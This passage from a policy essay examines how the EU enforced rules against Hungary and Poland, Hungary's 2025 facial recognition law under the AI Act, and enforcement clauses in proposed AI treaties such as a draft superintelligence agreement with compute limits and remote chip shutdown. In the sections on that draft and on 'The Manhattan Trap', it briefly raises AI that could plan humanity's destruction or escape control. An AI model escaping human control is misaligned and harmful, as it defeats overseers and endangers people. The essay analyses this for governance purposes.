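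In September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Hungary's lawsuit over the committee's ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). The judges held that the decision was a political choice in foreign policy, over which EU courts generally have no jurisdiction, so they did not rule on whether the committee had followed the voting rules. In November Magyar's government withdrew two similar cases, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The method works only against a state that has abstained, so a government that has lost its vote this way can vote no next time. The EU was punishing Hungary over the rule of law, so it is also an awkward precedent that no court would check whether the other states had counted the votes correctly.

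A more powerful method is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets ministers take emergency measures by qualified majority when the economy is in serious difficulty. The EU has immobilised about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Until December 2025 the freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so Hungary could have released the money by refusing once. On 12 December 2025 ministers used Article 122 to ban any transfer of the assets back to Russia. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The ministers argued that returning the money to a state at war on Europe's border would severely damage the economy. Orbán called the move unlawful and said it abolished unanimity.

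Orbán had a point, because the governments had frozen the assets as a foreign policy sanction and changed the legal basis when the veto became inconvenient. Almost any important foreign policy decision has economic effects, so a loose reading of Article 122 could remove the veto from many of them. But the risk to the economy was real, and the Court can fully review a measure under Article 122, unlike one in foreign policy. Emergency powers also can't get around every veto, since opening a chapter in Ukraine's membership talks could not plausibly be called an economic emergency.

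The last method is to act as a smaller group. Under "enhanced cooperation", at least nine states can use the EU's institutions to go further than the rest, and only those taking part vote and pay. Governments financed the €90 billion loan this way, without Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The other 24 will pay around €3 billion a year in interest, according to *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026).

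The loan still needed Hungary's consent for one part of its legislation. *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027* (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026) describes three pieces: one creating the loan, one adapting an existing aid programme to pay it out, and one changing the long-term budget so that it could guarantee the borrowing. The third needed unanimity, and Orbán blocked it. The 24 could have given national guarantees instead, but that would have taken time and needed the approval of many parliaments. The 24 had relied on the word Orbán gave in December and left the vote he could block until last.

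Hungary's vetoes on the €50 billion and the €90 billion loan each ended within about two months. Its vetoes on Ukraine's accession and on payments from the European Peace Facility lasted about two years, until Hungarians elected a new government. The other states could lend or give Ukraine money themselves, so their threat to go ahead without Hungary was credible, and in December 2022 they had prepared a way to guarantee the €18 billion loan on their own. They had no such substitute for Hungary's consent to accession or to the Peace Facility payments.

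### What an offender could block elsewhere

A state penalized for breaking an AI agreement could veto the agreement's own decisions. A compute threshold needs regular revision, because developers learn to train better models with the same amount of computing. If every revision needs unanimity, the offender can refuse to lower the threshold until the others drop its penalty, and the limit becomes looser each year without any new breach. It could block the inspectors' budget and the admission of new members in the same way. The drafters could let a large majority decide these matters. Where they want unanimity, the vote should come before the other members commit themselves, so that no state can block a decision afterwards, as Orbán did with the €90 billion loan.

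Other bodies are harder to protect against vetoes, because the drafters of an AI agreement cannot change those bodies' rules. The United States and China each have a veto in the UN Security Council, and NATO and the World Trade Organization decide by consensus. So does the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Russia is a member, and after 2022 it blocked many updates to the list of controlled items. The United States and several allies responded with the smaller-group method, adopting matching national controls on advanced chip-making equipment. This worked because those few countries make most of the equipment.

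An offender can also retaliate without a vote. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chip-makers and many other manufacturers need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. A treaty penalty on China or the United States would meet the same kind of response, though the American restrictions were not a penalty under any treaty.

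A clause forbidding members to trade a penalty for a favour elsewhere would be hard to enforce. Parliament could point to the timing, the public demand and the December 2023 summit, but Ćapeta still found its claim of misuse of powers unproven. Her other findings were easier to reach because a court can check whether a state has met the conditions without guessing at anyone's motives. The difficulty of proving motives is a further reason, beyond those in the Polish case, to let inspectors decide when to lift a penalty. The Commission had a reason to be lenient, because it judged Hungary's reforms and also wanted Ukraine's accession talks to open. The inspectors should not depend on the offender's vote for anything, including their budget.

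A complete separation might be unwise, though. Opening membership talks with a country at war may have been worth €10.2 billion, and governments in a crisis will want to be able to make such bargains. An AI agreement could allow this by letting a large majority of members openly waive a penalty for their own reasons, without pretending that the offender has complied. Those members would then have to defend the bargain to their voters, and the finding of breach would remain on the record.

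## Hungary's facial recognition law and the EU AI Act

In March 2025, six weeks after an EU ban on some police uses of facial recognition software took effect, Hungary's parliament gave the police wider powers to identify people with that software. Unlike Hungary's other disputes with the EU, this one concerned a shared rule about AI. The Commission never opened a case over it, and there is still no public evidence of how the police used the software.

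### What the AI Act forbids

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024 and binds public authorities as well as companies. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, meaning software that recognises people at a distance, usually by their faces, by comparing them with a database without significant delay.

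Police may still use live identification to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The state must first pass a law allowing this. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use, though in an emergency police may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. Joining a banned march clearly falls outside these exceptions.

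The Act treats matching after the event as "high-risk" and allows it under conditions. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, and they may not use it in an untargeted way with no link to a criminal offence. These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. So during the 2025 marches, the Act banned live matching but did not yet restrict later matching.

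### The law of March 2025

Parliament passed the law on 18 March 2025. It went from submission to the president's signature in about a day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Bans LGBT Pride Events* (2025). The law prohibits any assembly that breaks the 2021 law on LGBT content. Orbán had already told the organisers of Budapest Pride not to bother preparing for that year's march.

Organisers of a banned assembly face up to a year in prison, and participants face a fine of up to €500. The state can collect the fine like a tax after 30 days, even while an appeal is pending. According to the explanatory text in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny's *2025. évi III. törvény* (2025), the participants' offence covers only people who take part after police have told them on the spot that the assembly is banned.

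The same 2025 package extended police use of facial recognition to all petty offences, including jaywalking. Hungarian police had been able to use it in criminal investigations since 2015 and for petty offences punishable by imprisonment since 2024. Marchers had no lawful way to avoid the cameras, because covering one's face at a demonstration is a crime in Hungary.

### How the police match a face

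Three Hungarian rights groups (Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee) describe the procedure in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) to a United Nations expert. The police send an image from any source, such as a street camera or police footage of a demonstration, to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The software turns the face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the templates in a national register. It returns the five closest matches, from which the police can choose a suspect.

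Police may request a match only after they have opened formal proceedings, but the law does not specify how such proceedings begin or how many people a single proceeding can cover. The three groups argue that officers could open a case during a march, without asking a judge, and submit images of faces from the crowd. They argue that this makes the system near-real-time under the AI Act.

The Act's definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays", so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how long a delay must be to count as significant. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Under that test, it would be illegal to film a marcher at noon and run the search at one o'clock, while the march was still going on, but running it the next morning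 would fall outside the ban. The same system would be used in both cases, and only the police's or the ministry's own records would show when the search was run.

Police could hardly have identified a whole crowd live. The system would return five candidates for each face, so 10,000 faces would produce 50,000 candidates, at least 40,000 of them the wrong person. An officer who took two minutes to check each set of five would need more than 330 hours. But police could have identified a few selected marchers on the spot, and the ban sets no minimum number of people.

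Hungary could also have argued that the ban did not apply to petty offences, because it covers "law enforcement", which the Act defines mainly by reference to criminal offences. This argument is weak, because it would let police scan a crowd for jaywalkers but not for thieves. European courts also look at the nature of an offence and its penalty, whatever national law calls it. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the same point about how national law classifies an offence.

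### Budapest and Pécs

Several rights groups tried to hold their own LGBT march in Budapest in June 2025. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned police bans on their plans three times in four weeks, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). After the first ruling, the police gave permission only hours before the march was due, and the organisers postponed it. After each of the other two, the police issued a new ban.

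The police also banned Budapest Pride. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, which he said the law on assemblies did not cover. About 300,000 people marched on 28 June. Prosecutors charged him in January 2026 and proposed a fine without a trial. The court suspended the case in March to put questions about the law to the Constitutional Court, and prosecutors have since dropped the charges.

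Pécs, a city in southern Hungary, holds the only other annual Pride march in the country. Police banned it in September 2025, and the Kúria upheld the ban. Police also banned a gathering there for World Animal Day, because its organiser had close ties to the Pride organisers. About 10,000 people marched on 4 October. Prosecutors charged the Pride organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, in February 2026, and a month later the Pécs court also suspended its case and turned to the Constitutional Court. By then, he and four rights groups had taken Hungary to the European Court of Human Rights.

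There is much less evidence on facial recognition. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), mentions sightings of facial recognition vans at both marches. The vans show that police had the equipment there, but not that they ran a search. The authorities announced that they would not open petty offence proceedings against the Budapest marchers, and without proceedings the police had no legal basis under Hungarian law to match their faces, even later.

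Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the police, the ministries and other bodies for the type, accuracy, speed and capacity of the facial recognition software. They refused or said they did not hold the data. Police bodies said they kept no statistics on wrong identifications.

### The EU's response

On 25 March, a week after the vote, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU, 2025) called on the Commission to act. That month Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-chairs its group monitoring the AI Act, called Orbán's plan illegal, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance*. A Commission spokesperson said that live identification of marchers would breach the AI Act and that the Commission was analysing the law, according to Context's *Will Hungary use facial recognition at Pride and is it legal?*.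 The spokesperson gave no date for a conclusion.

The spokesperson also said that using facial recognition during or after the march would breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Police work on offences mostly falls under a companion directive, which lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Whichever law applies, this objection did not depend on the meaning of "real-time".

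In late May at least 17 EU governments publicly urged Hungary to change the law, and the Commission to use its powers if Hungary did not. In June nearly 50 human rights and digital rights groups asked the Commission to enforce the AI Act. Three days before the Budapest march, Ursula von der Leyen called on Hungary to let it go ahead, but the Commission took no legal step.

On 30 September, four days before the Pécs march, ECNL and two partner groups asked the Commission to open an infringement case, seek a fast-track hearing and request an interim order (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). Two weeks after the march, ECNL's Karolina Iwanska accused the EU of signalling "through its silence" that governments could ignore essential safeguards. A year after the first letter, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged.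 As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have opened an infringement case over it.

The Commission can move faster than this. In 2018, 109 days passed between its formal notice to Poland and the interim order that returned the country's retired judges to work. At that pace, a case opened on the day Hungary passed its law would have produced an order in early July 2025, a week after the Budapest march and three months before the one in Pécs.

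The Commission may have preferred to wait for the Court's ruling on the 2021 law, because the Pride ban depended on that law. The ruling came in April 2026 and removed the legal ground for the ban. But the facial recognition rule covers every petty offence in Hungary, so a ruling against the 2021 law could not remove it.

### Who supervises the police

The AI Act leaves most supervision to national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but has no power to inspect a police force. Each state names a "market surveillance authority" to investigate breaches and impose penalties. For police use of high-risk biometric systems, this authority must be the data protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence.

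States had until 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect, to name their supervisors and set penalties, so Hungary was not yet obliged to have either on the day of the Budapest march. It issued the decree that completes its arrangements on 31 October, almost four weeks after the Pécs march.

The decree and Act LXXV of 2025 make the minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, according to the law firm CMS. The minister can stop unlawful conduct and impose fines. Where a sector already has its own supervisor, that body decides after getting the minister's opinion. CMS finds it unclear what happens in cases that neither covers, and gives data protection as an example. Police facial recognition may well be such a case.

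If the minister takes on the task, one cabinet member would supervise software that another runs for the police. The AI Act's independence requirement suggests giving the task to the data protection authority instead. That would be an improvement, but the president appoints the authority's head on the prime minister's proposal. Hungary also created the authority in 2012 after ending the previous commissioner's term early, which the Court later ruled illegal. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union complained to the authority in July 2025 about the refusals to provide information.

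A supervisor would also need to know when police had used the system. The Act requires police to notify the authorities of each live use, and the authorities to report to the Commission every year. But police do not have to give this notice if they classify their searches as after the event rather than live. The penalties are also uncertain, because the Act allows fines of up to €35 million for prohibited practices but lets each state decide how far its own public bodies can be fined.

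The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security, whichever body uses them. If intelligence officers and ordinary police use the same system, the Act still covers the police work, so Hungary could not have used this exclusion for facial recognition used to fine marchers.

The exclusion still leaves a large gap. Context, citing research for a group in the European Parliament, reports that Hungary has about 35,000 street cameras in a single searchable network called Dragonfly. If an intelligence service used those cameras to scan a march for its own purposes, the AI Act would not apply. If it then passed names to the police, the Act might apply, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

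### What remains of the law

The Budapest police accepted the 2026 march, held in June under Magyar's government, but the rules they had used against the previous march were still in force. Six civil society groups asked the government to repeal the ban and its penalties and to return the facial recognition law to its earlier scope, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). In July, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ, 2026) noted that the Court's ruling had emptied the ban of content but that the ban was still on the statute book.

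On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the provisions on LGBT content from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The ban on assemblies refers to that law, so police now have little to enforce against a Pride march. The facial recognition rule does not depend on the 2021 law. Reports of the vote mention no change to the rule, and there is no sign that parliament has repealed it since. Rights advocates welcomed the vote but asked for a review of the other discriminatory provisions, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection* (2026).

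No payment or court case depended on facial recognition, so Magyar's government had little reason to hurry. Hungarian police can still use the software to identify jaywalkers.

### A breach or an open question

Rights groups see a plain breach of the AI Act that the EU left unpunished. Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify peaceful marchers without a judge's approval, for an offence that carried only a fine. The government announced the law's purpose in advance, and the police brought the equipment. The groups think the Commission had all it needed to act in March 2025 but avoided another fight with Orbán.

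The case for not suing Hungary under the AI Act is that Article 5 bans the use of live identification, and nobody has shown that Hungary used it. Hungary's law also allowed searches after the event, which the AI Act did not yet restrict. No court had ruled on what counts as a "significant delay", the test that separates those searches from live identification. If the Commission had sued and lost, the ruling would have weakened a new ban in its first test.

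That defence explains why the Commission might not have won on Article 5, but it does not justify doing nothing for 20 months. In 1974 the Court ruled against France for keeping a law that reserved jobs on merchant ships for French sailors. France said it did not apply the law to other Europeans, but the Court found that keeping it was unlawful because it left people unsure of their rights. The precedent is imperfect, since the French law was explicitly discriminatory and Hungary's could be applied without live matching. But the Commission could also have brought claims under the EU Charter's rights to privacy and assembly, where the delay before matching matters much less.

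Lack of proof is also a weaker excuse when the accused state holds the records. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Russian police had traced him after he carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester through the Moscow metro. Russia neither admitted nor denied using facial recognition. The judges accepted that it had, partly because Russian law did not require police to record such searches, which left Glukhin no way to prove that one had taken place.

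It is unproven whether Hungary's police broke the AI Act's ban, but it is much clearer that the EU failed to find out. The Commission could have sent a formal notice asking for the search records of 28 June and 4 October, and even a refusal would have been informative.

### Checking a state's own use of AI

An AI agreement that sets a compute threshold could run into the same difficulty. National regulators would probably inspect private developers, as the AI Act's authorities do. But the largest training run in a country might belong to its army or intelligence service, and a regulator who answers to the same government is unlikely to report it. The members would need outside inspectors with access to the state's own data centres. A government that accepts them in a company's buildings may refuse them in its own, just as EU states insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act.

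The definition of a training run could cause as much delay as the definition of "real-time". Developers often train a model further after the main run, and the members might disagree over whether that computing counts towards the limit. The accused state would choose the reading that suits it and report nothing. To reduce the problem, the members could give a technical panel a few weeks to rule on such disputes and require states to keep tamper-proof logs of large computing jobs. They could also agree, as the judges in Glukhin's case effectively did, that a state which withholds its records cannot use the lack of proof as a defence.

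## Enforcement clauses in AI agreements, signed and proposed

The first binding international treaty on AI gives its members far weaker enforcement tools than the EU used against Hungary and Poland, and it has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China had not signed. The EU signed for all its members, so Hungary and Poland are not listed separately.

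The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and by October no other signatory had done so. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members.

States that join the Convention must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess the risks of AI systems and offer remedies to people whose rights the systems violate. The Convention sets no compute threshold, and each state decides whether any use of AI deserves a ban. Its rules apply in full to public authorities, but for private companies each state can either apply the same rules or take other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the rules to companies, the EU will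 do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow treaty, because most signatories can comply without changing much.

The members will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each state must report on its own compliance within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. If a state breaches the Convention, the Conference cannot fine it, send inspectors or suspend its voting rights. The Conference can limit the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the Council's principles. The Council expelled Russia within three weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but no government would expect to be expelled for misusing AI.

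The Convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still respect international law, but the Convention creates no court to check that they do. In practice, the state that invokes the exemption decides whether it applies. The EU's judges, by contrast, can examine a national security claim, such as Hungary's, and reject it.

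A weak first treaty can lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. If AI agreements follow that path, their enforcement clauses will have to come from proposals that nobody has signed yet.

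### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most complete of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such a text today.

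The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the limit for new runs, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), though not all of these proposals would ban training above the threshold.

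Two definitions in the draft address the problem the EU had with Hungary's facial recognition, where nobody could show what the police had done. A "training run" includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a government could not easily split one large run into stages and count only the first. The members would also presume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would have to show that the run took place and how large it was, but not what the developer intended.

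For runs in the monitored range, the developer must hand over its code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. If either country's inspectors refuse, the run cannot start, so a veto helps enforce the limit. The Iranian snapback similarly prevented Iran's friends from using a veto to block the return of sanctions. The approval requirement works only at sites the inspectors know about.

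The computing limits themselves are less secure, because developers learn to do more with the same computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could let the change lapse. If one of them kept doing this for two years, about as long as Hungary blocked Ukraine's accession talks, a training run at the old limit could produce what had once taken nine times as much computing. The draft's ban on research into better training methods should slow these gains, though research is harder to monitor than chips.

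### When the accused sits on the Council

The Executive Council, which has authority over the technical body, would at first consist of only the United States and China, but could admit other members later. If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in China, Article XI would give China 36 hours to acknowledge the American complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation were unconvincing, the United States could ask the Council for a ruling or for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

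A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council, as does every "proactive" decision, a term the draft doesn't define. No clause stops an accused member from voting, so China could block an inspection of itself and probably the ruling as well. The United States could do the same if China complained. Article 7 of the EU treaty at least takes away the accused state's vote in its own case, so Hungary needed an ally to protect it, while an accused member of this Council would not.

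Council members also fund the agreement's regular budget, which they adopt by consensus, and each can overrule the technical body. An accused superpower could therefore obstruct the inspectors by blocking their funding as well as by overruling that body.

Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the voting rule. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accused state nor its accuser votes. The rule matters only if a member is willing to request an inspection, and none did in the convention's first 25 years.

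For any state outside the Council, the draft improves on Article 7. Two governments would have to agree that Brazil, for example, had broken the limits, whereas the EU needed 26 to agree on Hungary. A close partner of either power might still escape a finding against it, but a state could no longer rely on one friendly government among dozens to block one.

The paper defends consensus on the grounds that decision-making must reflect who holds the power, and that no agreement can work without the United States and China. This is probably right about what the two governments would sign. Each would also run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learns, so neither would depend on the Council to detect cheating. Treaties between two rivals have worked this way before, though slowly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range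 missiles, and the two argued for five years until the United States withdrew in 2019.

The draft's short deadlines don't solve this problem, because they apply to the accused state's replies and the Council has no deadline for its ruling. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that members take action themselves. The members would have to impose any sanctions.

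Even five days may be too long to stop a run in progress. The paper estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the work divided evenly, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours, so a state could finish the run before it had to acknowledge the complaint. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 10,000 chips nearly four months, which would leave time for a ruling if the Council could give one.

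### What members may do alone

Article XII of the draft allows any member to act without the Council's permission. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions" to prevent it. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

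No ally can block action against an offender, and the conditions for ending the action are public from the start. Such conditions would have spared the EU some of the argument over releasing Poland's money. But the member that acts also judges the evidence. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, probably by consensus again, so the United States could block a finding against an American strike. A mistaken strike on a data centre would do far more damage than the EU governments' hasty measures against Austria in 2000.

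The right to act alone also favours powerful members. A small member could cut its trade with China at great cost to itself, but it could not disable a Chinese data centre. The legal basis for acting alone is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and most international lawyers doubt that a training run would qualify. The Charter prevails over any other treaty, so the draft could not override it.

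Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but caution that precedents show what is feasible, not what will work. Iran responded by restricting international inspectors. A strike on an AI project could likewise destroy one site and end inspectors' access to all the others. The draft forbids members to retaliate against a justified action, but a government that has already exceeded the compute threshold would hardly feel bound by that clause.

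### Switching off chips remotely

A less violent option is to build the penalty into the hardware. Article VII lists several ways to check what chips are doing, including a mechanism that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The EU had no similar power in the Turów mine dispute, where it could fine Poland but could not physically stop the mining.

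The weakness is again the Council, because if disabling chips requires consensus, China would have to agree to the shutdown of Chinese chips. The commentary on withdrawal discusses stronger versions that are not in the draft itself. The two powers could install killswitches that allow each to shut down the other's data centres permanently. Or every new chip could require regular licences from several states and stop working if they withheld them, so the offender would need other states' consent to keep its chips running.

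Accepting such a switch would be a considerable risk for a state, because a rival might use it during a trade dispute or a war, or a hacker might trigger it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action where a verification tool can also be used to punish. That protects an innocent state, but it brings back the unanimity problem if the accused is among the parties who must approve. One compromise would be to require approval from, say, four of five designated states other than the accused.

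The technology is also unfinished. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for the research needed to make the mechanisms secure, even where cheating states fear getting caught. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in another one or two years. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors, cameras and the technical body's power to order that unverifiable chips stay off. Either superpower can veto that body's decisions.

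### Leaving the agreement

A state may leave the draft agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms control treaties. During that year it must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or render them inoperable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions. This is far stricter than the EU's exit clause, which lets a member leave with its economy intact.

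It would deter a state that depends on the others. North Korea, an example the commentary acknowledges, is the harder case, because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its arsenal despite UN sanctions. A government that has decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres during its last year as a member.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes only four months' notice for withdrawal. The short period is meant to protect members if a state outside the agreement catches up by acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. Members need time to respond before that state finishes its data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. If members had to wait a year, the outsider could overtake them. Four months is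 short compared with other treaties, though not exceptionally so. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

Finke assumes that outsiders might catch up, while the institute's draft is meant to stop them from getting chips at all. So the right notice period depends on whether the export controls work. Finke also argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. An easy exit may lead a state to leave openly instead of cheating. But it would not have changed Orbán's behaviour, because Hungary could have left the EU at any time and preferred to keep its EU funding, market access and veto.

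### Reputation, fear and verification

Finke assumes that members cannot halt one another's AI development and that great powers face only minor material penalties, so a member that breaks the agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, to find terms that would survive weak enforcement. They are also close to the Framework Convention as it stands.

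The EU's record suggests that reputation would restrain some governments and not others. No other government sided with Hungary in court over its law on LGBT content, but Orbán kept the law, and condemnation in Brussels did him little harm with Hungarian voters. Germany, by contrast, affirmed the primacy of EU law within months of the Commission's complaint. A government that broke an AI limit to stay ahead of a rival would probably have support at home.

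A more optimistic argument is that fear will keep states to an agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence is also a case against it. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The system might also escape control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the country's own political order. Informed governments should therefore want to hold back as long as the others do. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand this, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

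They describe this as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back then yields 10*q* on average and racing yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, each state would have reason to comply even if verification were quite poor.

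The confidence a government needs before it holds back depends on how much it values racing alone. If it sets that value at 9 instead of 2, it must be more than 50% confident that the other state will hold back too. Above 10, no degree of confidence is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume informed and rational governments that care mainly about survival, and conclude that enforcement would then seldom be needed. But governments disagree about the risks of AI, and one that signs out of fear may lose an election to a party that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Hungary and Poland both changed course through elections after joining the EU.

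Fear also does little to prevent smaller breaches. A state might train a model at twice the limit to help its software companies, confident that the result would be nowhere near superintelligence. If several states did so, the limit would soon have no effect, even though none of them had wanted a race.

Other researchers have concentrated on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers ways to locate chips and check what they are doing, but expressly excludes enforcement. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could back one another up: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones need substantial research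 before they could withstand a determined state.

Good detection makes a sanction more likely, but the EU seldom had trouble detecting breaches. Poland and Hungary published most of their offending laws in their official gazettes, and the EU still took years to penalize them. The facial recognition dispute is the exception. For such cases, Baker and colleagues note in their work on verification that members can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, as the nuclear inspection system does.

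Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause dangerous development. This would put trained people in charge of the decision. But each institute answers to its own government, a weakness it would share with Hungary's arrangements for supervising its police.

### What members could withhold

The EU's strongest means of pressure on Hungary and Poland was money that they wanted, received regularly and could not get elsewhere. An AI agreement would probably have a small budget, but its members might control other things that a signatory wants, receives regularly and cannot get elsewhere.

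| What members could withhold | When the offender would feel it | Who would feel it least |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Gradually, as existing chips age | States that make their own |
| Machines for making chips, and their maintenance | Within months for maintenance, over years for new machines | States with their own suppliers |
| Cloud computing | At once | States with large data centres of their own |
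| Access to leading AI models and shared research | At once | States with leading models of their own |

Chips are the most promising point of leverage because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft would normally allow chip sales between members but not to outsiders. Members could treat a signatory that breaks the agreement as an outsider.

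An embargo on new chips acts slowly. If chips last about four years, a state that can buy no more still has roughly three-quarters of its computing power after a year. A stock of chips would delay the effect on an offender, as leftover EU money did for Law and Justice. The draft would let the Council cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling, which would shorten the delay. Cutting off cloud access works faster, but it would also harm hospitals and companies uninvolved in the breach. An AI agreement could exempt such users, much as the EU's Conditionality Regulation protects people who rely on EU money.

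The states with the most to lose from these measures are the least likely to train a dangerous model. A country without chip plants or frontier laboratories has little prospect of building superintelligence, and it depends on other countries for everything in the table. It might join an agreement to get cheap computing or help with security. The others could then hold it to its promises much as the EU hoped to hold Hungary, with a better chance of success, since it has no domestic industry that could replace what it lost.

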